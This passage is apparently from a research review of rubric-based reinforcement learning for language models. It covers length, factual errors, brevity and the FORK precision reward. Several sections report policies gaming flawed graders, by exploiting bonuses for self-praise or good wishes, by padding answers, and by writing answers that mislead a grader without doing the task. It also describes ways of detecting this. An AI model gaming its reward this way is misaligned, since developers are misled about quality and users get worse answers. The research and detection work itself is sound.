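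How soon a policy finds such an error depends on how often the rewarded feature appears in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a rubric grader a known bias by adding a bonus for certain words, good wishes, self-praise or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, it exploited the bonus for good wishes from about step 68, but the bonus for self-praise only from step 460. Early in training, good wishes had been about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise had been more common in bad ones, so training on the correct part of the reward discouraged self-praise at first. Once the policy had found the bonus, its HealthBench score was 36.1, against 47.4 for a run without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

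GPT-4o-mini's mistakes are probably easy to find in this sense. An answer that meets half of a criterion is usually better than one that ignores it, so the policy starts to produce these partial answers while it is still improving.

A flawed grader does not always lead to exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used language models to judge mathematics answers and found exploitation in 12 of 36 main runs. It defines "exploitation rate" differently, as the share of all sampled outputs that are wrong but accepted, so its rates are not comparable with the 39% and 65% above.

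### Using the policy's own probabilities to stop training

The exploitation rate needs three frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They place the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. The policy then computes how probable each answer is with the rubric in view and without it:

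$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\right]$$

*C* is the rubric, *y* is an answer written with the rubric in view, and *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token. If the policy gives the tokens of *y* a typical probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, from the prompt alone, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric.

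Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, then levelled off or widened again. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training grader's reward peaked at or near the end.

Longer answers and predictable phrases alone do not seem to explain why the gap closes. It closed more steadily under GPT-OSS-120B, where medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length, than under GPT-4o-mini, where they grew to 4.1 times. The team also checked that the answers written with the rubric in view had not deteriorated. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the base model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it, so it could already meet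 most criteria when given them.

The practical benefit is modest. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap is also measured against the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric omits. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though graders without the rubric rated the final answers below the base model's.

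### What a better grader leaves

Those ratings given without the rubric fell less when the model was trained with a better grader. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Changing the grader removed a little over half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science, but these estimates come from single training runs.

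The remainder is partly grader error, because GPT-OSS-120B still gave 15% to 21% of its new medical credits for criteria that the entire panel rejected. The rubric also contributes, because the panel's own preference reversed when it judged without the rubric.

Developers also can't count on an accurate grader staying accurate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller graders to imitate it. Policies exploited every grader that scored without reasoning first, though this took longer with larger graders. Giving one of these graders a rubric raised its agreement with the reference from 87.8 to 89.7 but did not prevent the exploitation. Policies trained with graders that did reason first scored well with GPT-OSS-120B, but one of these policies had learned to write answers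 that misled GPT-OSS-120B without doing the task. Those answers also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

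## Why longer answers contain more errors, and when shorter ones do

Even with an accurate grader, training made the medical answers longer and lowered their ratings for factual correctness. The two changes are linked partly because a longer answer usually makes more claims, and any claim can be wrong. It is harder to establish whether the individual claims also become less reliable. On some questions, the shorter answer is more likely to contain an error.

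### Counting claims

Suppose one in ten of a model's claims is false. An answer with 20 claims then contains two errors on average, and an answer with 50 contains five. Factual precision is 90% in both cases, but the rating on Mahmoud and colleagues' scale, which counts errors, drops from about 5 to 1.

| Claims | Error rate | Correct claims | Errors | Factual precision | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
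| 20 | 10% | 18 | 2 | 90% | 5 |
| 50 | 10% | 45 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 48 | 2 | 96% | 5 |

The long answer's error rate would have to fall from 10% to 4% to match the short answer's rating. If errors occur independently at the 10% rate, about 12% of the 20-claim answers contain no errors, compared with only 0.5% of the 50-claim answers.

A lower rating for factual correctness can therefore mean that a model makes more claims, that a larger share of its claims is false, or both. Developers can reduce the number of claims by shortening answers, but this helps much less when a model's first ten claims are already unreliable.

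### Claims and errors during training

Over the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the total and incorrect claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They then checked whether answers that met more criteria than other answers to the same prompt also contained more errors. In the table, +1 would mean that two quantities rise in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation:

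| Satisfaction of | Correlation with total claims | With incorrect claims | With error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mentions | +0.272 | +0.175 | +0.087 |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **+0.439** | **+0.204** | **−0.008** |
| Constraints | −0.120 | −0.141 | −0.131 |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **+0.004** | **−0.078** | **−0.122** |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but their error rate was about the same. The 20-claim and 50-claim answers in the example differ in this way. Answers that respected more constraints made fewer claims and had a slightly lower error rate. Answers that mentioned more of the required topics, which they can do without saying anything specific, had a slightly higher error rate.

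This gives limited support to the view that the accuracy rating fell mainly because the answers made more claims. A correlation of 0.204 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in errors among answers to the same prompt. The figure of −0.008 describes how the error rate varies with the criteria met, not how it changes over training, so the error rate could have risen during training for some other reason.

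On HealthBench, the three correlations for presence-based criteria were weaker but had the same signs (+0.166, +0.071 and −0.013). Mahmoud and colleagues report that the error rate there generally stayed level or rose during training, so less reliable claims may have contributed to the loss of accuracy on those prompts.

Errors probably grew more slowly than the text. If errors had grown in proportion to length, an answer with one or two would have ended up with roughly three to six and a rating of 3 or lower, but the mean rating fell only to 4.00. Padding is a likely reason, since repeating the same advice adds characters but few new claims.

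### Why pooling the prompts hides the relation

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers within each prompt because prompts differ in difficulty. On a hard question, a model meets few criteria and makes many errors. On an easy question, it meets many and makes few. This invented example follows one prompt of each kind through training:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt: criteria met | 50% | 60% | 70% |
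| Easy prompt: errors | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard prompt: criteria met | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hard prompt: errors | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Within each prompt, answers that meet more criteria contain more errors, with a correlation of +1. But pooling all six answers gives a correlation of −0.63, because the high scores all come from the easy prompt, whose answers contain few errors. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pooling the real data also made it look as if meeting more criteria was unrelated to false claims, or even went with fewer of them.

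The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average over all checkpoints from its values:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i$$

Here *x<sub>i,t</sub>* is the value for prompt *i* at checkpoint *t*, and *x̄<sub>i</sub>* is that prompt's average. In the example, the scores on both prompts become −10, 0 and +10 points and the errors become −1, 0 and +1. The pooled correlation is now +1, the same as within each prompt.

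This removes only the fixed differences between prompts. Rubric scores, length and the number of claims all rise during training, so they would correlate somewhat even if none affected the others.

### Whether the claims become less reliable

A better test varies the answer's length while keeping the question and the model the same. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A language model split the answers into single facts and checked each one against a Wikipedia page, then against Google results if the page did not support it. For 786 facts that people had also checked, this method matched the majority's verdict 89% of the time.

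In the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. But longer answers contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. If five times as many words make about five times as many claims, the longest biographies contain almost nine times as many errors as the shortest. The drop in precision alone would multiply errors by only about 1.7.

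One possible cause of the decline is that early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues found that a claim was slightly more likely to be false when the previous one was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but found no significant effect beyond the next claim. They also changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point. Precision across all the text after the first sentence was 91.2% with the false opening and 90.8% with the original.

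The amount of preceding text made little difference to precision. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The career section's precision was 92.5% when the early-life section had 100 words and 92.3% when it had about 400.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer answers contain more errors mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well and fills the remaining space with less certain ones. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two parts. For early life and personal life, for example, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

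That is good evidence that length reduces accuracy mainly when there is little left to say, although it comes mostly from one model. The checking method may also exaggerate the effect, because it counts a claim as false if neither Wikipedia nor Google supports it, and the minor details that fill a long answer are harder to find online than the basic facts.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) give more weight to earlier errors as a cause of mistakes in long answers. They used a language model to help write five factual questions on each of 600 topics. Sixteen small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question alone and then all five in one response. In the combined responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. The chance that the next answer was right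 dropped from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones.

These runs are weaker evidence than the altered first sentences, because a model that knows little about a topic will get several answers wrong in a row even if none of them affects the next. As with the pooled prompts, differences in difficulty look like an effect of something else. Accuracy may also fall from the first question to the fifth partly because the first questions were easier. Most of the models answered only 30% to 50% of the questions correctly when asked them one at a time, but the average on the first question was 51.3%. Comparing the same questions asked alone and together avoids both problems, and almost every model was still more accurate when it answered them one at a time.

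Where the errors appear within an answer depends on the task:

- In summaries of long documents, *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that they concentrate near the end. The model has the document in front of it, so a shortage of remembered facts cannot fully explain this.
- In image captions by the model LLaVA-1.5, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found that 4.1% of the objects named in the first claim were not in the picture, compared with 17.9% in the fourth claim and later.
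- *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of the answers it examined.

Cutting off the end of an answer is therefore not a dependable way to remove its errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the length of the medical policy's answers and their error rate, although a seven-billion-parameter model that probably knows fewer facts than GPT-4o might be expected to have a higher error rate in longer answers. The rubrics may partly explain this, because their long lists of criteria encourage the policy to move on to new subjects, as in the biographies that covered two topics. A small effect would also be hard to detect. In an answer with 30 claims and an error rate of 10%, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about five percentage points, more than the whole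 decline in the biographies.

### When brief answers are less accurate

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested length instructions on 50 questions that a model answered from retrieved passages. Answers limited to one short sentence scored higher than detailed answers on faithfulness, which measures how well the passages support what an answer says. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with detailed answers scoring 0.824, answers with no length instruction 0.791 and concise ones 0.714. Being short had raised the concise answers' scores, but they were less faithful than their length would predict. The unadjusted scores are the better guide for choosing an instruction, because users read the answers at their actual length.

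Asking for a short answer can make a model less likely to correct a mistake in the question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tests 17 models on questions taken from satirical articles and misleading forum posts. Some prompts only told the model to answer the user's question, while others asked for an answer that was brief, concise or a few words long. Asking for brevity had a statistically significant effect on 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The other six, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, showed no significant effect.

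One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. The plan is fictional, but a model that must answer in a few words can simply name a country. A longer answer is not necessarily better. Le Jeune and colleagues print a sample failure in which the model names Italy and then describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

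Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, explains the effect by arguing that rebuttals need space, so a model that must be brief can either invent a short answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful. This is plausible for complicated misconceptions, but a basic correction can be very short. If someone asks how much paracetamol it takes to kill the flu virus, the model can answer "None; it only relieves symptoms." The judges in Phare also accepted a statement that the event never happened or that the model did not know of it. A request for a few words may also imply that the question has a short, factual answer, which makes the false premise more believable. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

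It also measures something narrower than accuracy. When a question was reasonable and only the original answer was satirical, the judges passed any response that did not repeat the satire, even if it was wrong. The result therefore shows that instructions to be brief make many models more likely to go along with a false story, but not that they make ordinary factual answers less accurate.

Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Giskard added them in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested. Reasoning models were better than others at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but had no statistically significant advantage when the falsehood was hidden in a leading question or a subtle premise. The comparison did not measure whether instructions to be brief still make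 models worse at rejecting falsehoods.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports large gains from brevity on problems with a single correct answer. From 1,485 benchmark problems, Hakim selected 115 on which small models had done better than large ones, and told the models to answer mathematical problems in under 50 words and reading questions in under 10. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

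The gain is probably inflated, because Hakim chose problems that large models had tended to fail and small models had tended to solve. Some of those results would have been due to chance or to the wording of the prompt, so almost any new instruction should have narrowed the gap. Brevity also did not help on the reading questions, which require a model to combine several sentences. There, the gap between large and small models grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. When the prompt allowed only the final answer, accuracy fell for both groups, which suggests that the models needed some of the text to work out the solution.

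A developer's own tests can also miss the harm a brevity instruction does. In April 2026, Anthropic added one to its programming tool, Claude Code, because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at length. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the tool's instructions at a time. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after release.

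## Adding a precision term to the coverage reward

A word limit removes useful sentences as readily as useless ones. Ryu and colleagues, whose medical run ended in answers that repeatedly started over, tried a more selective change to the reward, in which false or unnecessary sentences lower an answer's score.

Their diagnosis uses two terms from the study of search engines. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. A search that returns every document has perfect recall but very low precision. Coverage is a form of recall, and the standard reward has no term for precision, so adding a sentence may raise the reward and rarely lowers it.

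In one of their science examples, a policy trained on coverage correctly calculates that a force does 2π of work as a particle moves round a circle. It then adds a "verification" step claiming that the force field is conservative, which would make the work zero. It dismisses the contradiction and keeps its first result. The reference grader marked the whole step as unnecessary.

### How FORK scores an answer

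The new reward, FORK, needs a grader to do more than check criteria. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and drops greetings, headings and transitions. For every criterion that the answer meets, the grader then lists the units that serve it. Each criterion has one point of credit, whatever its weight in the rubric, and those units share it equally:

$$c_i=\sum_{j:\,K_j>0}\frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

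Here *m<sub>ji</sub>* is 1 if unit *i* serves criterion *j*, *K<sub>j</sub>* is the number of units that serve criterion *j*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the total credit of unit *i*. The grader sets a threshold for the answer and counts a unit as necessary if its credit reaches that threshold. The threshold varies because some questions call for a list, which spreads one point over many sentences. In a separate step, the grader checks whether each unit is factually correct, and a single error fails the whole unit.

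Here is an invented answer to the earlier paracetamol question, with a threshold of 0.5. The table leaves out credit for criterion 4, the pitfall, which no particular sentence satisfies.

| Unit | Criterion served | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours." | 1 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| "Keep to 4 g in 24 hours, because more will make you drowsy." | 2 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
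| "It takes up to an hour to work." | 3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| "You may not feel better for the first hour." | 3 | 0.5 | No (repeat) | Yes |
| "Paracetamol has been on sale since the 1950s." | None | 0 | No | Yes |

The formula gives the two sentences about the first hour equal credit because it does not distinguish a statement from its repetition. The prompt used to set the threshold therefore also includes an instruction to remove later units that only repeat earlier ones.

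Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, which is two out of five here, or 0.40. This is stricter than factual precision, which would count the true sentence about the 1950s in the answer's favour. FORK combines precision, *P*, with coverage, *R*, in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

When β is 1, precision and coverage count equally, and a higher β favours coverage. The answer above meets all four criteria, so its coverage is 1.00, but its F1 score (the value at β = 1) is only 0.57.

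The formula also changes the reward for padding. Suppose an answer has 20 units, 10 of them necessary and correct, and covers 0.33 of the rubric. If the policy adds 20 more units and one of them is necessary and correct, coverage rises to 0.36 but precision falls from 0.50 to 0.275.

| Reward | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| F-score, β = 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
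| F-score, β = 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| F-score, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

At β = 1, coverage would have had to rise to about 0.72 for the extra units not to lower the reward. At β = 2, the penalty for adding them almost disappears.

A simple average of precision and coverage would also penalise this padding but would encourage answers that include too little. A terse answer with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.1 has an F1 score of only 0.18, but its average is 0.50, higher than the 0.415 of the unpadded answer above. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the average, coverage was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% under F1, and precision rose by only 2.1 points.

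### Results in medicine and science

The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training grader was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 did the final evaluation. To measure precision, it was shown the rubric and judged directly whether each unit was necessary and correct. It was not shown the rubric when it compared answers with the base model's. F1 is averaged over answers, so it can't be calculated exactly from the two columns before it.

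| Reward in medical training | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Length (characters) | Wins against base model | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 26.3% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Coverage, heavier absence-based weights | 36.4% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
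| Coverage, criteria updated during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 31.3% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Standard training raised coverage by 13 points, but it nearly halved precision, and F1 barely changed. FORK kept about three quarters of the coverage gain and raised precision above the base model's. Compared with the base model's answers, FORK's were 45% longer and those from standard training were almost four times as long.

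The standard run was unusually bad. Many of its answers probably ran until the 2,000-token limit cut them off, and it did worse against the base model than the version Mahmoud and colleagues trained. The gap between 3.1% and 68.0% therefore exaggerates how much FORK would improve on a milder coverage run. FORK's win rate against the base model does not depend on that comparison.

FORK won those comparisons mostly by being more complete. On the 1-to-7 scales, completeness rose from the base model's 4.83 to 5.73, and safety from 5.46 to 6.06. Factual correctness (4.90 to 4.81) and relevance hardly changed, while conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49. FORK avoided the loss of accuracy that came with coverage training, but it did not make the model more accurate than the base model.

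Training can achieve much of the gain in win rate without splitting answers into units. For the "overall preference" reward, the grader compared each answer with one from the base model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This comparison is similar to the final test, and the resulting model won almost as often as FORK's. FORK's model had a clearer advantage in coverage, where it scored five points higher.

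The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main evaluation uses instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour short, accurate answers. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different instructions, FORK's medical win rate rose to 84.8%, but a variant with much longer answers overtook it, rising from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues left the coverage rewards out of this second test because they had done so badly in the first. Given how much the variant's win rate changed, it is unclear how the coverage rewards would have done under the new instructions.

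In science, FORK ran with β = 1.25. ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions kept out of training, served as the outside test:

| Reward in science training | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | Wins | ResearchQA coverage | ResearchQA wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.3% | 41.8% | 2,673 | – | 48.3% | – |
| Standard coverage | 31.4% | 33.5% | 4,453 | 38.6% | 64.4% | 16.1% |
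| Coverage, two general criteria added | 31.8% | 37.9% | 4,128 | 42.5% | 62.1% | 26.6% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 30.4% | 45.1% | 3,038 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 67.1% |

The pattern is the same, though standard training did less damage on the science prompts, as in the earlier experiments. On ResearchQA, FORK lost about a third of the coverage gained from standard training.

### Why the weaker repairs failed

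The two general criteria measured much the same things as FORK. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. But each graded the whole answer as a single pass or fail, so further faults carried no extra penalty once an answer had failed, as with RubricHub's own correctness criteria.

A variant of FORK drops the credit system and asks the grader whether each unit is necessary and correct. Scoring units this way and combining the result with coverage by F1 raised the win rate from 4.3% to 44.0% and halved the length. Adding the credit system raised the win rate further, to 68.0%.

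The idea of a general criterion comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). Models trained on checklists had sometimes written an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the paper added a requirement to address the request without excessive or off-topic content, and gave it the maximum weight of 100. The grader in that paper scored each item from 0 to 100 and averaged 25 attempts. Further padding could still lower the score, which may be why the approach looked more promising there.

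Heavier absence-based weights did not help reliably either. The grader set the new weights after reading each answer, with instructions to make the penalty for a violation at least as large as what the answer could gain from additional content. The small medical gain did not carry over to HealthBench, where the win rate was slightly below that of standard training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that when the reward is a sum, a policy can offset a deduction by adding more content.

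*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that updates the criteria during training, which should catch faults that nobody foresaw. Before each update, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight new criteria. Some of these target padding, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

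They also give a mathematical argument for it. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric lists only some of them, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit but does not guarantee a smaller error. A new criterion that rewards content also adds to the policy's incentive to write more.

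In their own tests, Rezaei and colleagues found clear gains, but length seems to explain most of them. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, training with human-written rubrics raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and updating the criteria raised it to between 54.0% and 55.0%. After adjustment for length, the win rate was about 28% for both the base model and the human-written rubrics, and 30.4% to 31.5% for the updated criteria. In the medical runs by Ryu and colleagues, the method gave the highest coverage of all, but its answers were still 3.6 times as long as the base model's.

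### Refining the rubric before training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, improved the list of criteria in advance. Their argument starts from the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally produce when it also penalises drift from the base model. That policy multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

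$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here π₀ is the base model and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.95 is boosted about 8,000 times as much as an answer with a reward of 0.05. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore matter far more than mistakes in ranking the worst, so a rubric has to separate excellent answers from good ones.

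GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers and added or revised rubric criteria to capture the differences. It then did the same with the two answers that scored highest on the revised rubric. In the health domain, a policy trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one the policy was trained from. One round of refinement with strong answers raised this to 26.5%, and four rounds with answers from a wider range of models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, which probably favours the rubrics it wrote.

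Refining the rubrics delayed the decline late in training but did not prevent it. When comparing two strong answers, even the refined rubrics picked the one the judge preferred less than half the time, counting ties as misses. The changes also favoured content over restrictions, as demands for explicit statements or justifications were the most common type (16.7%), while penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%.

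RubricHub had already compared strong answers to produce stricter criteria, and training on its rubrics still led to the 3.1% win rate. A longer, stricter list does not penalise content outside it. But refining the criteria could make FORK's judgements of necessity more reliable, because they depend on what the list contains.

### When useful content counts as surplus

One refined rubric from Zhang and colleagues shows the difficulty. For a patient with serious symptoms, comparing two strong answers produced a new criterion requiring the answer to say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Under the initial rubric, FORK would have given no credit to a sentence with only that advice, just like the sentence about paracetamol's history. A policy trained with FORK could therefore learn to leave out advice a doctor would want included.

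The precision term can also reward text that the reader doesn't need. The rubric for the patient with the red foot requires the sentence "I am an AI assistant", which would therefore earn a full point of credit. This may be why FORK's measured precision rose above the base model's while its conciseness rating fell, since GPT-5.4 was given the rubric when it judged which units were necessary but not when it rated conciseness. FORK's printed answer to a question about an allergic cough still covers five classes of drug and ends with four further recommendations.

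Precision against a short list can fall even when the added content is good. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a system that added missing details to draft notes of therapy sessions. On one measure, the drafts' precision against the therapists' own short notes fell from 26.3% to 22.0%, although the session transcripts supported most of the added claims.

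A possible remedy is to give partial credit to true claims that are missing from the reference. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives full credit to claims in a video description that match the reference description, half credit to other claims that the video supports, and none to the rest. If a description makes 20 claims, of which 10 match the reference, six are true additions and four are unsupported, its precision is (10 + 3) / 20, or 0.65. If the true additions earned no credit, its precision would be 0.50.

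Gao and colleagues' full reward reached a precision of 48.2% and a recall of 36.3% on one benchmark, compared with 42.0% and 36.0% for a version that gave the additions full credit. The main comparison does not include a version that gives them no credit, so it does not show that half credit is better than FORK's approach. They also had to cap how much the additions could raise recall, because without the cap the model learned to add many correct but redundant details.

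Their grader could check each claim against the video. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an F1 reward to train a model to write clinical notes, with claims checked against the doctor's conversation with the patient. Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, so neither improved at the other's expense. FORK's grader has no such source for a medical question and relies on its existing knowledge.

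Necessity is also hard to grade. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders with the majority judgement of three frontier models on 40 answers. The grader they chose had a correlation of 0.85 for overall preference, 0.72 for whether a criterion was met, 0.70 for factual correctness and only 0.53 for necessity. The credit system is meant to reduce this problem by replacing a direct question about necessity with narrower ones.

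They tested the credit system by deleting units from 40 answers, starting with those it had labelled unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone, whereas it declined steadily when the labels came from asking the grader directly. Because the test measures the loss against the same rubric, it shows that the credit system finds units that do not serve the rubric, but not whether readers would miss them.

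### The remaining trade-off between coverage and precision

Comparing the rewards gives an idea of what is lost when coverage increases on the medical test set. The "prompt-specific precision criteria" variant, whose results differ widely between judges, checks each unit against rules written before training. These rules are based on a comparison of a base-model answer with one from a coverage-trained model.

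| Reward | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of precision and coverage | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| FORK, β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |
| F1 with prompt-specific precision criteria | 38.0% | 35.1% |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| Coverage, criteria updated during training | 38.7% | 26.8% |

With β at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage of standard training with almost twice the precision and answers less than half as long. It also beat the base model on both coverage and precision.

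As coverage rose, each further point came with a larger loss of precision. Going from β = 1 to β = 1.25 raised coverage by 3.3 points and lowered precision by 4.2. The next 2.2 points of coverage, gained with the prompt-specific criteria, lowered precision by 13.9 points, and the last 0.7 lowered it by another 8.3. Raising β to 2 gave lower coverage and lower precision than β = 1.25. Ryu and colleagues leave the best value of β open.

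The loss of coverage also varies with the questions. On HealthBench, FORK with β = 1 covered 25.2% of the rubric, compared with 25.9% for standard training. On ResearchQA, FORK covered 5.5 points less than standard training, even with β set to favour coverage.

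## How adding up criteria lets easy ones pay for a missed one

FORK's coverage term is still a weighted sum, so an answer can miss the most important point and regain the lost score by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this "compensation" and tests how much of the decline in medical answers it explains.

### An example with five criteria

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Suppose a rubric for this message has five criteria of equal weight (the criteria are invented):

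| | Criterion | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs urgent medical care | When to get help |
| 2 | Asks how old the baby is | When to get help |
| 3 | Lists other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | When to get help |
| 4 | Suggests offering feeds more often | Care at home |
| 5 | Explains how to take the baby's temperature | Care at home |

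In a plain sum, each criterion the answer meets adds 0.2 to the reward. The alternative is to split the criteria into two groups, with combined weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and add a group's weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

| Answer | Criteria met | Sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: when to get help, nothing else | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: everything except urgent care for young babies | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
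| C: care at home only | 4, 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: urgent care for young babies, and a question about age | 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum ranks B above A, although the parents of a feverish two-month-old could follow B and stay at home. Grouping reverses that order. It also gives B no more than C, because an incomplete group scores zero. The drawback is that answer D scores zero for omitting the other warning signs, even though it contains the decisive advice.

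Grouping also changes which criteria are worth learning. If the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* for criterion *i*, the expected reward grows with *p<sub>i</sub>* at this rate:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

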